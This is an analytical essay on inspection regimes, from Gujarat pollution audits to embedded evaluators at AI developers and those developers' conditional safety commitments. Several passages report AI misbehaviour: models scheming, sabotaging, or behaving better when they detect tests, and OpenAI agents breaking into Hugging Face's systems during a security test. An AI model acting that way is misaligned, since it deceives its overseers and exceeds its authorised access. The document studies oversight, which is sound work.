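Duflo and colleagues also tested more frequent government inspections, raising the number from two to four a year at a randomly chosen half of the plants. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis the plants' pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. Duflo and colleagues think this was because a citation was still several steps away from a penalty. The two estimates are too imprecise to prove that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections, but they suggest that frequent visits are not enough.

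Bond ratings show a similar bias in a rich country. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Moody's tended to give the same bonds higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to about Moody's level. In 2016, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined thousands of audits of working conditions in factories that supply foreign brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them than when the buyer did. Plants and buyers were not randomly assigned in that study, so the Gujarat experiment remains the stronger evidence.

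### What wins consent and what works

A company may accept inspections that achieve nothing and refuse ones that would work. Suppose it has a safety problem that would cost K to fix. Let q be the chance that inspectors find the problem and report it honestly, and F what the company would then lose. The company will fix the problem if

q × F ≥ K

Otherwise it is cheaper to take the risk. Now let A be the routine cost of being inspected, such as staff time and the danger of leaks, and M everything the company gains by joining, including any stricter law it avoids. It will volunteer if

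M > A + (K or q × F, whichever is smaller)

The numbers below are invented, with K at 6 and A at 1:

| Inspection scheme | Gain from joining (M) | Expected penalty (q × F) | Total cost to the company | Does it join? | Does it fix the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Yes | No |
| Strict | 5 | 8 | 1 + 6 = 7 | No | No |
| Strict, with more to gain | 8 | 8 | 1 + 6 = 7 | Yes | Yes |

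A company with no problem to fix pays only the routine cost of 1, so it joins all three schemes. The lenient scheme therefore attracts every company but changes nothing, while the strict one at first attracts only the companies that need it least. A company with a problem will agree to join a scheme and change its conduct only if the penalty exceeds the cost of fixing the problem and the gain from joining exceeds A + K.

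Responsible Care resembles the lenient scheme, at least for pollution, and it did attract the dirtier companies. INPO is closer to the last row, because a company that refused it could lose its insurance. The audits in Gujarat raised q, the chance of an honest report, but the regulator did not need the plants' consent.

Companies can make a scheme more lenient without appearing to. If they choose their own auditor or limit the audit to management systems, q falls. If they keep the results private, F usually falls. Such a scheme should lose its value once customers realise how little it reveals, but they may never find out. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because good and bad companies can display the same certificate. Outsiders learn much more when a company accepts terms that only one with little to hide would accept. A strict human rights court works in the same way, because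 an insincere reformer should avoid joining it.

Confidentiality is a harder case than the choice of auditor because it can raise q while lowering F. Employees may admit mistakes to a visiting engineer that they would never admit to a newspaper. INPO could keep its grades from the public and still be effective because rival executives, an insurer and a regulator that could close plants all learned enough to act. If nobody in a position to act learned the findings, even very candid reports would have little effect.

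After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010 and caused America's largest offshore oil spill, the oil spill commission wanted American oil companies to create a body similar to INPO. It recognised that oil companies competed more than nuclear ones, used more varied technology and feared that inspectors drawn from rivals would see their secrets. It also wanted the new body to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, which had resisted mandatory safety management rules for years. In 2011 the institute set up a Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

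In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of environmental auditors to plants. It did not need each plant's consent because the law already required the audits.

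## The terms on which AI developers admit external evaluators

The companies that train the most capable AI models can usually refuse outside evaluators, whereas Gujarat's plants had to let auditors in. WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 no law required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. An external evaluator therefore needs the developer's consent, and the developer can attach conditions.

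### What evaluators do

Evaluators usually give a model questions or staged situations and study how it responds. Some test what the model can do, for instance whether it could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Evaluators may also examine the developer, to see whether its staff monitor the model properly and whether its safeguards work.

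Until recently, outside evaluators did most of their testing shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a typical example from July 2026, when Apollo, which specialises in such tests, checked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. Evaluators often have to hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, was supposed to get five business days with OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

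Giving external evaluators more time would not solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which evaluators cannot judge by questioning a model. Models can also increasingly detect tests, and may behave better as a result.

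In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Apollo points out that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer. They can examine checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of training, and look for what in the training might have caused an unwanted behavior. They may also be able to ask the engineers about it. However, the model may still act differently outside the situations they test.

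### From early access to embedded evaluators

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. Sixteen companies made broader safety promises at a summit in Seoul the following year. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to the company's next major model. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements with the institute in August 2024.

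These agreements led to some real testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release. The testers included the American and British government institutes, METR (a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI) and Apollo. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two new security flaws in an OpenAI product. But testers mostly got access to a model or product, and saw much less of how the company had trained it or used it internally.

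New promises superseded these in September 2026. Anthropic said it would admit embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who could observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models. On 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Google, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) have promised less. All three signed the White House accord of 29 September, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". None appears to have announced an embedded evaluator by early December. In 2025 Google and xAI also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which calls for external evaluation of the riskiest models but allows exceptions. Meta refused to sign the code.

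### Anthropic hires Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI unit, leads the evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over the next five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The choice raises a question about Accenture's independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, as Gujarat's plants paid their auditors under the old system. Since December 2025, the two companies have also run a joint business group that encourages other firms to adopt Anthropic's products, so a damning report could hurt sales that Accenture is helping to make. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. According to WUSF, the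 press releases announcing the appointment did not address the conflict.

Anthropic accepts that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled. It has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would remove the most direct conflict of interest. But an evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on a developer. METR, for example, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, although METR approved the final text.

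On paper, Anthropic has promised more access than any other developer, but it is harder to tell what Accenture will be free to publish or what will happen if it finds something serious.

### A trial at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation before either promise. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

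The researchers found weaknesses in the system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and they could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published the summary on 22 October.

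The trial is good evidence that embedded evaluators can find things a company has missed, even in three weeks, but readers have no way to tell how serious the findings were.

During the same summer, OpenAI let researchers from the two nonprofits investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but their access to records was much less useful because they lacked the time to read them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the researchers later said that the agents' analysis was often wrong or incomplete.

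### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each has a different task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quote much of what the company said about them.

| Evaluator | Task | What it may see |
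|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | Code, data, training results and checkpoints for agreed models and periods |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training to find and correct bad behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, in Goodfire's words |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
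| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results.)

METR seems to have the most freedom to decide what to investigate, though only within the training run that OpenAI selected. In October it had proposed a broader assessment, ideally with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion.

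Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement shows best how access and restrictions fit together. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether models try to subvert the rules and safeguards that keep them, or later models, under human control. Their four questions are:

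- Does training encourage subversion?
- Can tests provoke it?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses the models internally?
- Would anyone be able to detect the reasoning behind it?

To answer them, Apollo can examine relevant code and datasets and query intermediate checkpoints. It can also see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available record of the model's reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This is far more than a tester normally sees before release. With only the finished model, Apollo might find that the model deceives people, but would struggle to learn whether training had rewarded the deception.

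OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) also reports. That promise is hard to check because the most embarrassing records about an unreleased model may well be commercially sensitive too, and OpenAI is the first to decide which reason applies.

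Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three questions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it.

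Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds this in the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. If it finds no logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do unfair damage. But it also lets the company being evaluated block a claim that may be true and that only its staff can confirm.

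The most valuable term may be Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". METR and Redwood had no equivalent right to disclose redactions in the summer. Apollo's readers should at least learn where evidence is missing, even if they can't see it.

### How the terms compare

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in similar detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and a more complete assessment should follow in early 2027.

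| Term | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person Transluce sends |
| Who pays | Anthropic | Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What it may see | Access comparable to an employee's, as promised | Agreed models and records, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
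| Who controls publication | Not settled when Anthropic made the appointment | Transluce writes the report, but OpenAI can request redactions and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Whether access can be withdrawn | The promise is voluntary | Transluce lists no penalty for ending the pilot early |
| What follows an adverse finding | No fixed consequence known | A board committee receives the full report, but Transluce lists no duty to act on it |

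The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Evaluators wanted to work inside AI companies largely because some dangers appear before release. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, and if it finds something alarming, it can tell OpenAI but not the public.

The board committee is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under commitments OpenAI made to two state attorneys general in 2025, the committee can halt a model's release, so an adverse finding reaches people with real power over OpenAI. Transluce can also bring the committee disputes over access. But the committee's members are directors of OpenAI's parent organisation, whereas the nuclear industry's inspectors could also report serious problems to a government agency with the power to close a plant.

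Evaluators have little leverage over these terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can refuse terms it finds too restrictive, but the developer can probably find another that will accept them.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Altman had promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what evaluators may investigate.

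OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally.

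The critics are right that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise. Employees do not normally need permission to talk to a colleague about work, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to choose such credible partners, but he also thinks they do not meet the promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less, and did not mention the promise.

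OpenAI has reason to be careful, because developers fear that evaluators could carry valuable secrets to rivals, as drug companies feared biological weapons inspectors would. But some safeguards against this need not restrict the questions evaluators ask. OpenAI used escorts and company devices in the summer, and its new protocols include cooling-off periods. It also calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still keep the promise.

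### Three dismissals

About a week before 8 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, for which Korbak was the main technical contact with METR.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang thinks the dismissals showed the remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or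 worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the three had described. They denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said they would not discuss individual cases further. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed people who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

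The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, and the researchers say it has not told them either.

The dismissals may affect evaluators in either case. An engineer who knows that colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information but doesn't know what they did wrong will probably say less to an outsider. Nuclear inspectors got candid answers partly because plant workers expected their comments to stay confidential. At OpenAI, evaluators may get cautious answers even from employees on the approved list.

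The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI included METR among the four evaluators it announced in November, but for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

### How much these agreements resemble optional clauses

The agreements resemble the optional clauses of the European Convention on Human Rights in that nobody had to accept them. Developers accepted different amounts of scrutiny. OpenAI let outsiders see unreleased models, while Google, Meta and xAI apparently admitted no embedded evaluators. A developer can also sign up for a short period and extend it if it proves tolerable, as Britain did when it accepted the Strasbourg court's jurisdiction for three years in 1966.

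But once Britain had accepted the court, it could not choose which complaints the judges heard or edit their rulings. OpenAI agrees the questions in advance and can ask for redactions. It also has some control over who brings problems to the evaluators. Apollo's terms put an unapproved employee with a concern in roughly the position Johanna Airey would have faced if the Strasbourg judges had needed to involve the Irish government before discussing her case with her.

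Election observation may be a closer comparison. A government that invites foreign observers chooses whom to admit and can restrict where they go. The observers may still uncover fraud, and can embarrass the government by reporting that it kept them out of certain polling stations. The government can then decline to invite them back.

Apollo may already be in this position. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that the team might be unable to answer its main questions. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, reportedly said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". If the report is accurate, the right to describe limits is working as intended, because the public learned of the problem within three weeks of the announcement. But Apollo cannot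 make OpenAI restore the access.

These agreements therefore do little to bind a developer's future managers. If OpenAI's next chief executive dislikes embedded evaluators, the company can let the pilots expire and accept some bad publicity. A court may be harder to avoid, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents that it would never have chosen to show an evaluator. California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

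## Whether AI developers accept obligations only when rivals are bound

Admitting evaluators costs a developer some staff time and some secrecy, but it doesn't stop the developer from training its next model. Other safety measures do. A company that holds a model back for three months may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait, and if the rival's model is just as dangerous, the delay may not make the world much safer. A government that cuts its tariffs or its weapons alone has a similar problem. If developers respond to it as governments do, one would expect them to:

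- make cheap, reversible commitments alone
- make costly commitments only if their rivals make them too
- prefer laws that bind everyone to promises that bind only themselves

Suppose, for example, that a three-month delay is worth 3 to a developer because it lowers the risk of a disaster. The delay costs 6 in lost sales if rivals go ahead, but only 1 if they all wait. The developer will refuse to wait alone but will agree to a joint delay. If admitting evaluators is also worth 3 and costs 1 whatever rivals do, the developer can admit them before its rivals do. But a developer should still oppose a law that is worth 3 to it but costs it 4, even if the law also binds its rivals.

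### Conditions about competitors

The leading developers publish policies on how they will handle dangerous models. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

The reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, is very close to the argument for reciprocity. The overall danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it expects to achieve whatever others do from more ambitious measures that it recommends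 to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

Anthropic thinks that once models can automate AI research, developers should be able to stop even the most capable governments from stealing those models. But its own plan is to fund ambitious research projects on how to do this.

Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or have helped to roughly double the pace of AI progress.

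| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a "significant lead" |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

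Anthropic thus promises to wait when its lead is large enough to allow it, or when its rivals are also being careful. As the second prediction implies, it makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, where waiting would put it at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not oblige it to do so.

The conditions are also hard to meet. Anthropic promises to match its close competitors only if it has "strong evidence" about all of them, so one secretive company is enough to release it from the promise. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

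Some critics saw the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy as a major retreat. Many readers had understood the promise to pause as unconditional, but Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments. The promise was never strongly binding, because the company's own board can approve a new version of the policy, and the company has issued nine versions since September 2023.

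The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not make OpenAI's safeguards initially conditional on what rivals do, but it lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more cautious than the rival. This resembles the escape clause in a trade agreement, except that OpenAI pays no compensation for using it. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. In it, Google warns that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

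All three companies therefore attach conditions to the measures that could slow them down. Anthropic also makes two commitments that don't depend on what rivals do, and both are small burdens compared with a delay. It promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to have outsiders review any report that covers a highly capable model and whose public version omits important information. The reviewers may criticise Anthropic freely as long as they don't disclose confidential details.

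### The step Anthropic took alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers had to slow down because AI was speeding up AI development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do.

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Each developer, though he wants governments to require it |
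| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Developers in democracies together, with help from governments |
| Coordination with authoritarian states | Governments |

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other two would limit how fast it could improve its models, and it did not offer to take them alone. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This pattern fits the first two predictions well, but competition law could also produce it.

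A promise among rivals to release better products more slowly could be illegal, as the German carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning was. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging", so even a developer willing to join a slowdown might need the government's help to arrange it. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object, but a favourable answer does not stop a state or a customer from suing, and only Congress could give them a secure exemption.

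Copying a rival's public promise is much safer legally than making an agreement with the rival. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman matched the commitment to embedded evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

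Amodei also meant his first step to make the others possible. He calls it the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that embedded evaluators would help companies set voluntary standards while they wait for legislation. But evaluators inside Anthropic can only reassure other companies about Anthropic. To rely on a joint slowdown, Anthropic would need evaluators inside OpenAI, Google and xAI as well. It may therefore have gone first partly in the hope that they would follow. Such an offer is weak evidence that a developer cares little about reciprocity.

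Trade secrets make the exchange harder. To check how fast a company is progressing, evaluators would have to see what it most wants to hide, such as its new training methods and how much computing power it uses. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks intellectual property helps explain why neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised. The risk of exposing secrets depends partly on what rivals do, since a developer that gives access alone is the only one whose secrets can leak. When all developers give access, they share an interest in strict rules against leaks, and each has something to lose if it exploits one.

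### A delay without a deal

The best evidence against the second prediction came in late November, when Anthropic announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. No rival had agreed to wait, and he did not make the delay conditional on a rival doing the same.

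Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it gave up nearly half of that lead.

The delay may have cost less than that. Anthropic used the time partly to protect its models and research from theft, which helps its business as well as safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have been ready to start in November anyway. Investors do not seem to have minded. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company's shares were up 8% after the announcement, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

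Amodei has also defended Anthropic's record with a longer list of costly decisions, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The list includes delaying the company's Mythos model, filtering out many requests about biology, and a clash with the Department of War. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but suspects that circumstances sometimes forced the company's decisions.

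The same post reproduces a list of contrary evidence from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin cites Anthropic's deals for $500 billion in computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this can delay while it leads, but will find delaying much harder once a rival catches up.

Anthropic has delayed a model without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so a strict version of the second prediction is wrong. But the delay has been a matter of weeks, at a time Anthropic chose, and the company can end it whenever it likes. It has not promised to continue the delay if a rival pulls ahead.

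### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies made the same promise at the same time. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Donald Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

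- controls to monitor models during training and use
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors to receive reports and see that the company fixes problems

The outside auditor's job is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor can find that a company's controls work as the company intended without deciding whether its next model is safe to train. The auditors who certified American chemical companies had a similar task, and their visits had no discernible effect on emissions.

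Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The companies also promised to meet regularly and develop common standards. The accord is a statement signed by the president and six executives, and it does not exempt those meetings from competition law because a president cannot suspend a statute that way.

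Nobody can enforce the accord. Congress did not pass it, it creates no new regulatory requirements, and no agency is responsible for checking whether the companies comply. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The six companies signed together, but none made its promise conditional on the others keeping theirs, so the commitments were not reciprocal. Each company would also find it hard to know whether the others had kept their promises, because each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board. Rivals can usually sustain a demanding agreement only if they have a fair chance of noticing when someone cheats, but these six had promised so little that they could do without it.

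Meta's decision to sign is the most revealing because the company had refused to sign the European code of practice, which also calls for outside evaluation and covers Meta's main rivals. The obvious difference is that the code has legal consequences.

### Laws that would bind everyone

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Developers may do all of this testing themselves, but the European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

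The code of practice requires more of developers that sign it. Signing is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and developers that don't sign must show it by other means. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer has searched properly for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

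American states have mostly asked for disclosure instead.

| Measure | External assessment | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Independent evaluation, with two exceptions | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | An independent audit every year from 2026 | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments. Musk supported it |
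| California SB 53 (signed in 2025) | None, but developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted companies that had signed the EU code to count as compliant |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025, in force from January 2027) | None, with disclosure rules similar to California's | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it but asked for a federal law |

SB 1047 does not fit the third prediction well. It would have required the same yearly audits of every large developer operating in California, yet most of the leading ones opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. The opponents may have thought the bill would burden them more than binding their rivals would help them. Support came more easily once outside audits were no longer compulsory. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the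 requirement before the bill passed.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. The bill offered legal protection in exchange for outside scrutiny and required nothing of rivals. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest, but it did not require any developer to hire one.

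Under SB 53, California can fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. Anthropic responded by writing a separate compliance framework for the law and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so its more ambitious promises did not become legal obligations. Calvin complains that the legal version is weaker and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic says its scaling policy concentrates on the most important measures and that separate documents deal with legal duties.

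### What Anthropic wants the law to say

Anthropic has nevertheless asked for stricter rules than any of these American laws. In June 2026, when Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company proposed federal rules for the developers of the most powerful models. According to The Decoder, these developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also need at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A new system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

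This is close to what worked in Gujarat, where plants polluted less once they could no longer choose or pay their own auditors. But in the autumn Anthropic chose Accenture as its embedded evaluator, despite their commercial ties. No system for assigning evaluators exists, but Anthropic could have looked for a firm without such ties. It therefore wants the law to hold everyone to a stricter standard for choosing evaluators than it has adopted alone, as the third prediction implies.

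Amodei (2026) went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the general pace of progress. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and regulators could block a release, or even training and internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. No developer has voluntarily offered that power to anyone outside its own corporate structure.

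An earlier Anthropic proposal suggests a less flattering motive. A draft bill the company had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, a proposed federal law, that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that the draft set a very high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

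In his November essay, Amodei instead wrote that a federal law should be a minimum, that states should be free to go further "in most areas", and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Either Anthropic changed its mind after the criticism or the leaked draft was an opening negotiating position. A company that wanted only to bind its rivals would not object to strict state laws, since they bind rivals too. Overriding those laws makes more sense for a company that also wants to limit its own obligations.

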